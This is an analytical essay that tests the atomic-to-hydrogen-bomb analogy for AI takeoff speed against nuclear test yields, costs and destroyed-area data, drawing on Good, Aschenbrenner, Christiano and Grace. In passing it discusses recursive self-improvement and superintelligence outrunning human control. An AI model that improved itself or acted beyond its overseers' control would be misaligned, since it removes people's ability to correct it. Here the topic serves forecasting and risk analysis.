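# The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and AI takeoff: what historical leaps in technology can and cannot show

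## What is being claimed when AI progress is compared to the atomic and hydrogen bombs?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would take months, years or decades. One argument for a fast takeoff draws on the history of nuclear weapons. In 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs, which release energy by splitting heavy atoms, on two Japanese cities. Seven years later it tested a hydrogen bomb, which also fuses light atoms and is far more powerful. Some writers expect AI to follow this pattern, making a second, larger leap soon after it reaches human level.

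### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

A takeoff begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the intellectual work that people do. It ends with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers define these terms differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) requires AGI to reach at least human level in every cognitive domain, so such a system would already exceed people in many of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects AGI as a yardstick, arguing that an AI system could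 endanger national security and still fail to qualify because it cannot fold clothes.

These choices affect how long a takeoff appears to last. A less demanding definition of AGI puts the start of takeoff earlier and makes it look longer, while a strict definition leaves out much of the progress because it happens before the start. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what AI will be able to do in every coming year and still disagree about the speed of takeoff.

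The British statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early argument that AI could rapidly surpass human intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later authors mostly say "superintelligence" instead of "ultraintelligence". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this substitution in a 2014 book, and that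 many writers now confusingly use both words interchangeably with AGI.

Good (1962) had already sketched a route to this point. Engineers would begin with a machine whose inborn capacity matched a small lizard's, spend far more to match a baby's, and then spend a little more to reach the level of "the baby Newton". They would teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Both versions assume that this step repeats. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the assumption explicit, describing one AI system that creates a better one, which creates a better one again. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Good did not estimate its speed in the 1965 passage. Each round of redesign could take a week or ten years, and each gain could be smaller than the one before.

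Writers also use different terms for speed. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses "hard takeoff" for a transition that takes minutes, hours or days and "soft takeoff" for one that takes many months or years. Sarma warns that the word "explosion" gives people an inaccurate picture. If designers had set the first systems' goals correctly, a hard takeoff could disrupt the world less than a soft one.

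Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines slow and fast takeoff by economic output in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, while an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year needs about 23 years to double. Christiano considers slow takeoff more likely. He argues that a slightly worse AGI is easier to build than a very good one, so somebody will build it first, and it would already transform the economy and military power. He thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern but names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, which is one reason the bombs keep coming up in the dispute.

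*Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to his label "slow takeoff". "Slow" here means smooth, and a smooth takeoff may bring drastic change sooner than a "fast" one, because weaker systems start transforming the world earlier. The paper suggests the terms "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff instead.

A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure of technology well ahead of its past trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. In 2007, for example, the ratings of chess programs rose in one step by a little more than five years' worth of earlier progress. Growth can also be very fast without a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of a smooth curve whose growth rate keeps rising. According to AI Impacts, Good's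 intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity either, because each round would go only a little faster than the last, though it might feel like one to people living through it.

### "The Bomb and The Super"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team at the AI company OpenAI, released a book-length series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, on 4 June 2024. In it, as Kannegieter (2024) summarises, he forecasts AGI as soon as 2027. The chapter on what comes next, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with Good's words, cut off just before the proviso about control. A short passage under the heading "The Bomb and The Super" follows, "the Super" being the hydrogen bomb. Laid out in steps, its argument runs:

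1. In the air raids on Tokyo, hundreds of bombers dropped thousands of tons of conventional bombs. Later the same year a single atomic bomb did similar damage to Hiroshima.
2. The atomic bomb was therefore "a more efficient bombing campaign". It did by cheaper means what air forces could already do.
3. Seven years later the hydrogen bomb multiplied yield, the energy of an explosion expressed as a weight of TNT, about a thousandfold. One bomb now held more explosive power than all the bombs dropped in the Second World War.
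4. An increase of that size changed what the weapon was for. The hydrogen bomb could annihilate a country.
5. AGI will stand to superintelligence as the atomic bomb stood to the hydrogen bomb.

Aschenbrenner explains the comparison near the end of the chapter. Human-level systems would in some sense be a more efficient version of what people already know, while the systems that follow, perhaps within a year, would be much more alien, and more powerful than all of humanity. In a footnote, he draws a practical warning from the Cold War, arguing that much of its danger arose because governments replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without revising their war plans to match.

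Readers can check the passage's claims about raids, yields and dates against the historical record, but the passage offers no support for its claim about AI: "So it will be with AGI and Superintelligence". Aschenbrenner gives a reason only later, and it concerns AI alone. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, he argues, millions of copies could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. (Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same computing power produce a more capable system.) Physicists designed the hydrogen bomb, so the history of the two bombs has no equivalent to AI doing the research that improves AI.

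The timing also differs. The hydrogen bomb came seven years after the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner mainly expects vastly superhuman systems to come a year after fully automated AI researchers, though perhaps within months and at most within a few years. Even someone who fully accepted the nuclear precedent would need the argument about automated research to justify expecting a gap of one year rather than seven.

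If the hydrogen bomb outdid the atomic bomb as Aschenbrenner describes, it is a counterexample to the natural assumption that a new technology's arrival matters more than later refinements. People who plan only for AGI may therefore be planning for the smaller event. The example would show that a second leap is possible, but not how likely one is in AI.

Aschenbrenner also doesn't specify which quantity in AI corresponds to a bomb's yield. Unlike explosions, machine intelligence has no common unit that works far above human level, and Genewein and colleagues list measuring it at that level as an unsolved problem. The closest substitute is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. But effective compute is an input to an AI system, as explosive material is to a bomb, and its relation to ability is uncertain. If ability grew in proportion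 to effective compute, a thousandfold increase in compute would multiply ability by a thousand. If each further gain in ability required ten times as much compute, the same increase would produce only three gains. Genewein and colleagues think either relation is possible, as is something in between. They also suspect that a series of transformative changes may describe AI progress better than a single great step.

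### Three comparisons under one name

Writers on AI have taken at least three different comparisons from nuclear history, and Aschenbrenner uses all of them. "The Bomb and The Super" is about successive weapon designs. The power of the best weapon available rises over years because people invent a new kind of device. The corresponding claim about AI is that one generation of systems will far outdo the one before.

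A separate comparison concerns the chain reaction inside a single pile of nuclear material. Builders can keep adding material with little effect until the pile passes a certain threshold, after which the reaction sustains itself and grows much faster than they can act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used the first nuclear reactor as an example in his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, where he called the analogy to self-improving AI "inexact" and left readers to work it out. He and Nate Soares returned to the reactor in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They are concerned about what happens once an AI system's improvements start to produce further improvements, and about how little warning there may be beforehand.

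Aschenbrenner begins his chapter with the leap from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb and ends it with Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and could not persuade anyone to take it seriously. "We must once again confront the possibility of a chain reaction", he writes. He is partly warning that AI researchers could repeat the mistake of Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr, who thought it prudent to play down the idea of a bomb that was only about half a decade away. This is a fair reason not to dismiss an idea merely because it sounds extreme. But many extreme ideas have come to nothing, so the fact that Szilard was right is not evidence about AI.

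The last comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In *IV. The Project*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast of what states do once they see a technology as decisive. In his account of the Manhattan Project, the government delayed and then committed suddenly. After a letter from Albert Einstein in 1939, it set up a committee and gave Fermi about $6,000. American officials ignored a British finding of March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* had used the same programme in 2020 to ask a different question, how anyone could tell that one very large, well-funded effort could now achieve AGI. It concedes to critics that today's open research culture differs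 from secret wartime work. *America's Superintelligence Project (2025)* notes that the US Congress has since received a formal recommendation for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme, and credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea to a wide public.

The term "crash programme" describes how a project is funded, organised and kept secret. A government could launch one for a technology that then improved gradually, and a technology could improve suddenly without government backing. The Manhattan Project is therefore weak evidence of how much more capable superintelligence would be than AGI, or how soon it would follow.

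The other two comparisons are easier to confuse, since both involve nuclear technology and a sudden change. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, separated them in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), nine years before Aschenbrenner wrote. She agreed that nuclear weapons were a striking discontinuity in the effectiveness of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. But she pointed out that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns the quick change of one nuclear pile from nearly inert to extremely reactive, which is unrelated to that jump.

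Grace then asked whether the behaviour of a pile could explain the jump in weapons. She noted that older explosives also work by chain reaction, so chain reactions alone cannot be what set nuclear weapons apart. She attributed the jump to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources that differ hugely in scale, with nothing in between. A more careful version of the idea is that nuclear weapons need a minimum quantity of material, which ruled out small, feeble ones and so hid what would otherwise have been a gradual climb. Grace answered that this threshold can account for only a tiny part of the leap, because only six and a half years separated the discovery of fission, late in 1938, from the first nuclear explosion. A steady climb in power spread over that whole period would still have packed roughly a thousand years' worth of progress, at the old rate, into each year.

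So neither fact supports the other. The history of weapons gives someone convinced that self-improving AI has a threshold no reason to expect a leap in technology, and the size of the leap in weapons is not evidence that AI has a threshold. Grace was writing about the step from TNT to the atomic bomb, but the point also applies to the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which was also a change of design. Aschenbrenner's chapter opens with that step and ends with the chain reaction, so a reader can easily conclude that two independent pieces of history support the same conclusion.

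### What the argument has to establish

The hydrogen bomb can count as evidence about AI takeoff only if the leap happened as Aschenbrenner describes it. His "thousand-fold" figure depends on which two explosions are compared and on whether an experimental device counts as a weapon. Even a large increase is a discontinuity only if it departs from the trend, so it also matters how quickly atomic bombs were improving in the meantime.

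For the comparison to hold, the historical leap must also have had the kind of effect that the AI leap is expected to have. Aschenbrenner infers from a bigger explosion that the weapon could annihilate countries. AI Impacts gives a reason for caution, which is that nuclear weapons were discontinuous in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness, which is closer to what a buyer of weapons cares about. If a thousandfold gain in yield brought a much smaller gain in military or political power, a thousandfold gain in some measure of AI might also have a less than proportional effect.

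The comparison also depends on how often technologies make such leaps. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, the set of past cases with which they compare a new one, and nuclear weapons are among the most dramatic cases anyone could pick. If most technologies improve steadily, one famous exception barely raises the probability that AI will leap ahead, and anyone who expects it to do so needs a reason specific to AI.

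That reason would have to be something that could cause a leap of comparable size. For nuclear weapons, it was that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI. Aschenbrenner's candidate is the automation of AI research. This is a different sort of cause and needs its own evidence about how much researchers' time and computing power each limit progress. If that evidence is good, takeoff could be fast whether or not the comparison with the hydrogen bomb holds.

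## How big and how sudden were the leaps to the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb?

The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945 and the first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, a little over seven years later. By official figures, the hydrogen device was about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but only 46 times as powerful as the largest explosion anyone had set off before it. How sudden the hydrogen bomb looks therefore depends largely on which earlier explosion it is compared with.

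### From fission to Hiroshima

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that physicists had been splitting uranium in the laboratory since 1934, but thought they were making new, heavier elements. Once Hahn's result became known, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each realised within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible. On 29 April 1939 the New York Times ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting about fission the same day.

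All five major powers in the Second World War tried to build a bomb. Ord calculates that once the American government had fully committed, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. Six and a half years passed between Hahn's discovery of fission and the first test, but nearly all the work took place in the second half.

The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a 15-kiloton bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a 21-kiloton bomb on Nagasaki three days later. The heaviest conventional bomb of the war, the British Grand Slam, weighed about ten tons including its casing, so even the smaller atomic bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful. By Grace's figures, this leap equalled thousands of years of progress at the slow rate at which explosives had been improving.

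### The argument over the "Super"

The hydrogen bomb was already an old idea when the United States tested one. Fermi raised it with the physicist Edward Teller in 1941, and a group that Oppenheimer brought together at Berkeley discussed it in the summer of 1942. The journalist William Laurence, whom the Manhattan Project let into its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recalls in *The hell bomb* his astonishment that scientists there were considering preliminary designs for a fusion bomb before anyone knew whether the atomic bomb would work. The scientists jokingly called the new weapon the "Superduper", or just the "Super".

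After the war, the United States gave the Super low priority and concentrated on atomic bombs. It tested only five of them from 1946 through 1950, two in 1946 and three in 1948.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, with an estimated yield of 22 kilotons, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Inaugural Soviet Nuclear Test*. The American, British and Canadian governments announced the explosion in September. American officials and scientists were by then urgently discussing a hydrogen bomb in private, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

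The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present endorsed the proposal. Six thought the United States should commit itself never to build the weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The committee's objections were mainly moral and political, but it gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

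The leap to the hydrogen bomb was so large partly by choice, because hardly anyone wanted a small one. In its report, the committee saw no limit to the power of a Super except the difficulty of delivering it. It accepted that smaller ones would be possible, but thought they had no chance of competing economically with fission bombs. Fermi and Rabi wrote that the weapon would be an advantage only if it released 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an ordinary atomic bomb.

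The committee also warned that only a full test would show whether a given bomb design worked. The record of yields could therefore stay the same through years of theoretical work and then change completely with a single test. Such a technology looks more sudden in a list of results than it does to the people developing it.

In November the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), sent President Truman a memorandum from the five commissioners, later printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. They expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. They thought that development would probably take at least three years and that the Soviet Union could probably build one in about the same time. Lilienthal and two colleagues recommended against development for the time being. The other two commissioners, Gordon Dean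 and Lewis Strauss, wanted to secretly approach the Soviet government about international controls, and to go ahead with development if that failed and the military agreed.

On 31 January 1950, in his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced that he had ordered the commission to keep working on every kind of atomic weapon, the hydrogen bomb among them. He was more cautious in his letter to Lilienthal the same day, which the archive lists as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (1950). There he told the commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon (one that uses fusion) was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Department of Defense.

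Calculations during 1950 cast serious doubt on the approach to the hydrogen bomb that scientists had pursued since the war. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed a new design idea, and the programme switched to it. The 1949 forecasts still turned out well. The first test came three years after the commissioners' memorandum, and its yield fell within their range. But the forecasters were partly lucky, because they made their estimates before anyone had thought of the idea used in the successful device.

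### The record of tests

All the American yields below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). The first Soviet yield is the estimate already mentioned, and the two later ones are the figures historians usually cite. Dates are local.

| Date | Explosion | Yield | Multiple of Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | Trinity, the first nuclear test | 21 kilotons | 1.4 |
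| August 1945 | Hiroshima | 15 kilotons | 1 |
| August 1945 | Nagasaki | 21 kilotons | 1.4 |
| July 1946 | Two American tests | 21 kilotons each | 1.4 |
| April–May 1948 | Three American tests | 37, 49 and 18 kilotons | 2.5, 3.3 and 1.2 |
| August 1949 | First Soviet test | 22 kilotons | 1.5 |
| April 1951 | Dog (American) | 81 kilotons | 5.4 |
| May 1951 | George (American), which used some fusion | 225 kilotons | 15 |
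| November 1952 | Mike, the first full-scale hydrogen device | 10.4 megatons | 693 |
| November 1952 | King, the largest American fission bomb | 500 kilotons | 33 |
| August 1953 | First Soviet test to use fusion | about 400 kilotons | 27 |
| March 1954 | Bravo, the largest American test | 15 megatons | 1,000 |
| November 1955 | First Soviet test above one megaton | about 1.6 megatons | 107 |
| May 1956 | Cherokee, the first American airdrop of a hydrogen bomb | 3.8 megatons | 253 |

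The Mike test brought more than nine thousand military personnel and two thousand civilians to the Pacific test site, according to *The Island is Missing!* (Lamm, 2010), an article for the US Army. The explosion destroyed the small island on which the device stood. A newspaper report appeared only a week later, based on one anonymous eyewitness, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The First Hydrogen Bomb* (2017). The public knew from Truman's statement that the government was working on a hydrogen bomb, but could not follow its progress.

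The United States tested King, a bomb that used only fission, about two weeks after Mike. It had hurried to prepare King in case Mike failed. King therefore shows what the country could have done in November 1952 if nobody had found a way to make a hydrogen bomb.

The 1954 Bravo test yielded 15 megatons, two to three times what its designers had predicted. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020) gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) as 6, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* as 5 to 6.

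Yields then grew much more slowly. The United States never tested anything larger than Bravo. The Soviet Union set the world record in 1961 with a test of about 50 megatons, less than five times the yield of Mike nine years earlier.

### How the baseline changes the leap

Mike's yield can be divided by several others, and each division answers a different question.

| Mike compared with | Yield | Ratio |
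|---|---|---|
| The Hiroshima bomb | 15 kilotons | 693 |
| The Nagasaki bomb | 21 kilotons | 495 |
| The largest test of 1948 | 49 kilotons | 212 |
| George, the largest earlier test | 225 kilotons | 46 |
| King, the largest American fission bomb | 500 kilotons | 21 |

The Hiroshima ratio measures the increase in nuclear weapons' power from their first use in 1945 to 1952, so it includes improvements to fission bombs as well as the addition of fusion. King, a fission bomb, was 33 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and Mike, which used fusion, was 21 times as powerful as King. Multiplying these factors gives 693. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), slightly more than half of the increase came from better fission bombs and the rest from fusion.

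The problem with the Hiroshima comparison could also arise with AI, if someone compares the first AGI with a superintelligence built several years later. Part of the difference would come from ordinary improvement in AGI over those years, which would have happened without any leap.

The ratio of 46 is a better measure of how far the record moved in one step, but it treats George as the last point on the old trend. The U.S. Department of Energy describes George as the first thermonuclear test explosion, so it could also count as the first part of the leap. In that case, the previous record was Dog's 81 kilotons, and Mike's yield was 128 times as large.

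The comparison with King gives the lowest ratio and shows most clearly what fusion added at the time, but because it is made on a single date, it misses how much more room for growth fusion offered. The United States never tested a pure fission bomb larger than King, whereas hydrogen bombs reached 15 megatons within sixteen months of Mike. The commissioners had already reported in 1949 that most people who had studied the Super thought it would make even the best foreseeable fission bomb look "puny".

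The size of a discontinuity also depends on the speed of earlier progress. Between Trinity in 1945 and George in 1951, the largest yield grew about elevenfold, or roughly 50 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have taken more than nine years to get from George's yield to Mike's. It took a year and a half, so Mike arrived about eight years ahead of the trend. Without George, the earlier trend is about 27 per cent a year, which puts Mike about nineteen years ahead. A trend based only on the fission bombs, from Trinity to King, puts Mike about seven years ahead.

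These calculations are rough because they rest on only a few data points, and the United States conducted no nuclear tests between May 1948 and January 1951. But in all of them, the 1952 leap equals years or perhaps two decades of earlier progress, while the 1945 leap equals thousands of years. The hydrogen bomb looks more gradual partly because nuclear weapons were already improving very quickly when it arrived. The atomic bomb is therefore a much stronger example of a sudden break in a trend, although the hydrogen bomb has the larger role in Aschenbrenner's argument.

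The Soviet Union reached the hydrogen bomb by an even more gradual route. Its largest test yield rose from about 42 kilotons in 1951 to 400 kilotons in 1953 and 1.6 megatons in 1955, increases of roughly tenfold and fourfold. The Soviet fusion test of 1953 was less powerful than King. Soviet designers deliberately limited the yield of the 1955 test, so the second increase could have been larger, but both increases were much smaller than the American jump from George to Mike.

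### Was Mike a bomb?

Mike was not a weapon, although it is counted as one in all these ratios. It weighed 82 tons, and Time describes it as an experimental device that nobody could have delivered to a target. Brookings calls Bravo the first deliverable thermonuclear device, and American aircraft could carry hydrogen bombs from 1954, but the United States did not drop one from an aircraft in a test until May 1956. A usable hydrogen bomb therefore came about nine years after the first atomic bomb, and the first American airdrop came almost eleven years after it.

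The leap is also smaller when measured per unit of weight. Grace gives the best explosive of 1945 a relative effectiveness of 4,500, meaning that each ton of it matched 4,500 tons of TNT. Mike weighed 82 tons and yielded the equivalent of 10.4 million tons of TNT, so its relative effectiveness was about 127,000, or 28 times the 1945 figure. Grace's best figure for 1960 is 5 million. Explosive power per unit of weight did rise about a thousandfold after 1945, but the rise took up to fifteen years and required many improvements after Mike.

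### Checking the "thousand-fold" claim

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that after seven years the hydrogen bomb "multiplied yields a thousand-fold once again". "Once again" is fair, since the Hiroshima bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful as any single conventional bomb. But the rest of the sentence combines the date of one test with the yield of another. The Mike test came seven years after Hiroshima and was 693 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Bravo test was exactly 1,000 times as powerful on the official figures, but it came after eight and a half years.

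Los Alamos estimated that the 15-kiloton figure for the Hiroshima bomb could be wrong by about a fifth in either direction. Mike's yield was still 578 times as large if the Hiroshima bomb yielded 18 kilotons, and 867 times as large if it yielded 12.

Popular accounts often round the figure up in the same way. Smithsonian Magazine and Lamm both describe Mike as a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. American Heritage's *Ivy Mike explosion* instead gives about 500 times the power of the first atomic bombs dropped on Japan, which is right for Nagasaki but too low for Hiroshima. "Thousand-fold" is acceptable as an order of magnitude, because 693 is much closer to a thousand than to a hundred, but it exaggerates Mike's power relative to the Hiroshima bomb by nearly half. Bravo was exactly a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb only because its designers made a mistake. The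 6 megatons they expected would have been 400 times the Hiroshima yield.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with all the bombs of the Second World War holds up. The American government's post-war bombing survey counted almost 2.7 million tons of Allied bombs in the European war and about 656,000 tons in the Pacific, or about 3.4 million tons in all. Lamm's article implies a similar total, though in a confusing sentence that seems to give Mike a yield of just over three megatons. Mike's actual yield was equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT, about three times the Allied total. Adding the bombs dropped by Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union would not bring the total close to Mike's yield. The comparison also favors the conventional bombs, because their weight includes metal casings.

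### Three ways to time the hydrogen bomb

Seven years passed between Hiroshima and the Mike test, but the hydrogen bomb's development took more or less time than that, depending on the starting point. It took ten or eleven years counting from the discussions of 1941 and 1942, which came before the first atomic bomb, and less than two years counting from the new design idea of early 1951.

The atomic bomb had a similar history. Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction twelve years before the first test. Hahn discovered fission six and a half years before the test, and the project had full government support for only about the last three. In both cases, a short period of intense work followed a long period of speculation. Someone who had followed the idea from the beginning would have waited a decade for the technology, but it would have seemed sudden to an observer who saw only the intense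 work.

Money and political decisions also affected the timing. The Super had low priority until the Soviet test of 1949, and Mike exploded two years and nine months after Truman's order. The United States might have had the weapon sooner if it had made it a priority in 1945, although more money would not necessarily have produced the missing idea. Without the Soviet test, the weapon might have come much later. The seven-year interval reflects early Cold War politics as well as the difficulty of the problem, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a second leap must follow a first.

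## Did a thousandfold gain in explosive power bring a thousandfold gain in anything else?

Governments bought nuclear weapons to destroy targets at an acceptable cost and to make rivals give way, and neither aim depends on yield alone. The first hydrogen device had about 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but most of the gains that mattered to governments were much smaller. The price of explosive energy did fall steeply, though apparently not in 1945.

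### The price of an explosion

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the cost of releasing the energy of one ton of TNT by different means, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| First atomic bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| First atomic bombs, with the Manhattan Project's cost spread over them | $111,000 |
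| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

AI Impacts therefore found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar to match the leap in power per kilogram. Some theories of gradual progress predict steady improvement in value per dollar but predict much less about power per kilogram, so the atomic bomb is weak evidence against them.

The estimates are rough, and AI Impacts calls the evidence weak. The $16,800 figure comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot before the Nagasaki mission what the bomb had cost, and the pilot replied "About $25 million". The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, whereas the nuclear figures cover much more of the weapon. A finished conventional bomb cost more than its filling, perhaps far more, so atomic bombs may have been cheaper for the same explosive power even in 1945. AI Impacts also could not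 measure a discontinuity in cost because it lacked a long series of earlier prices.

The table has no figure for an early hydrogen bomb, but arithmetic shows that fusion made explosive energy much cheaper. At $10,500 a ton, enough TNT to match the 15 megatons of the 1954 Bravo test would have cost about $160 billion, at least six times as much as the whole Manhattan Project. No hydrogen bomb cost anything like that. So the hydrogen bomb probably broke with the trend in cost per ton more sharply than the atomic bomb did, though it broke less sharply with the trend in yield.

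### From energy to destroyed cities

On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 American aircraft dropped 1,667 tons of bombs on Tokyo, and the fires destroyed 15.8 square miles, according to the American government's post-war bombing survey. At Hiroshima, one aircraft dropped one bomb, which destroyed 4.7 square miles.

Tokyo and Hiroshima had similar death tolls. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans around 1960 and later campaigned against them, gives a range of 80,000 to 120,000 deaths for Tokyo in *Building a Better Bomb* (2009). He calls the raid the largest single-day massacre in history, ahead of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The survey estimated that 70,000 to 80,000 people died at Hiroshima. Later estimates, which include people who died of burns, injuries and radiation by the end of 1945, are around 140,000. Aschenbrenner's statement that the two attacks had similar destructive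 power is therefore fair for deaths, although the area destroyed in Tokyo was more than three times as large.

The atomic bomb's main advantage was that it required far fewer aircraft. The survey calculated that 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of conventional bombs could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. The atomic bomb released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, so each ton of conventional bombs would have done as much damage as about seven tons of the atomic bomb's yield. Hundreds of aircraft can spread their bombs across a city, while much of the energy from a single explosion goes into a centre that it has already destroyed.

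Arms-control analysts allow for this waste with a measure called equivalent megatonnage. Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon* defines it as the yield in megatons raised to the power two-thirds. An explosion spreads through a volume, which grows as the cube of distance, but the area it destroys grows only as the square. For a weapon with 700 times the yield of another, the calculation runs:

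1. The distance at which the blast has a given strength grows as the cube root of yield. The cube root of 700 is about 8.9.
2. The destroyed area grows as the square of that distance, and 8.9 squared is about 79.

So a bomb with 700 times the energy destroys 79 times the area. Seventy-nine Hiroshima bombs, well spaced, would destroy the same area with a combined 1.2 megatons, about a ninth of the larger bomb's energy.

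The two-thirds rule covers blast but not fire. Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026) assumes that one megaton destroys about 20 square miles. The rule then gives 1.2 square miles for the Hiroshima bomb, a quarter of the area the survey found, and fire explains most of the difference. Drawing on work by the scholar Lynn Eden, Ellsberg writes in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009) that firestorms from most strategic weapons would reach two to five times as far as blast damage. If fire doubled the reach of the Hiroshima bomb but multiplied that of a hydrogen bomb by five, the ratio of areas would be nearly 500. So 79 is a reasonable estimate of the ratio for blast, but it may be much too low for blast and fire together.

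Cities are also limited in size. Ellsberg reports that a 1.1-megaton bomb could devastate a large city and that a larger metropolitan area might require two. If a 15-megaton bomb were dropped on the same city, much of its extra energy would hit suburbs and countryside.

American purchases came to reflect these diminishing returns. According to figures that the Department of Energy declassified in 1994, the total yield of the American arsenal peaked at about 20,500 megatons in 1960 and had fallen below 2,400 by 1994. The number of warheads kept rising until 1967. Nearly half the yield disappeared within a year of the peak, as the Air Force retired some of its largest bombs. That was too early for better accuracy to be the main cause, but accuracy mattered more later. By the cube-root rule, a warhead that lands twice as close to a strongly built target needs only an eighth of the yield to destroy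 it. Missiles could also carry several small warheads, and Ellsberg told The Real News Network that several small warheads from one submarine missile would kill more people than a single large one.

Some officers did want more power. In 1956 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, asked for a 60-megaton bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *Key Documents on Nuclear Weapons Policy, 1945-1990*. The largest weapon it ever received yielded 25 megatons.

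### Four years of monopoly

Even a modest gain in destroyed area could have given a country much more political power if no other country had made the same gain. Christiano considered this possibility in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* (2018). He asked how long a lead a country would have needed to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its will on all rivals.

Christiano compared the cost of killing people rather than the cost of energy. He took a figure of £5,000 per death, perhaps $10,000, from a thesis on conventional firebombing and assumed about 100,000 deaths per atomic bomb. On those numbers, the bombs made during the war cost roughly as much per death as firebombing, even with the Manhattan Project included. By 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred, they were about ten times cheaper. He concluded that nuclear weapons took about four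 years to develop and another four to overtake conventional explosives by a wide margin, at a time when the world economy took about twenty years to double. He guessed that a four-year lead would be decisive but a two-year lead would not. He presented this as a rough picture, listed ways it could be wrong and asked readers to correct it.

The United States had such a lead for four years and six weeks, from July 1945 to August 1949, when it was the only nuclear power, but it did not dominate the Soviet Union. Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and according to History News Network, the Soviet Union kept several million troops in Eastern Europe throughout the period.

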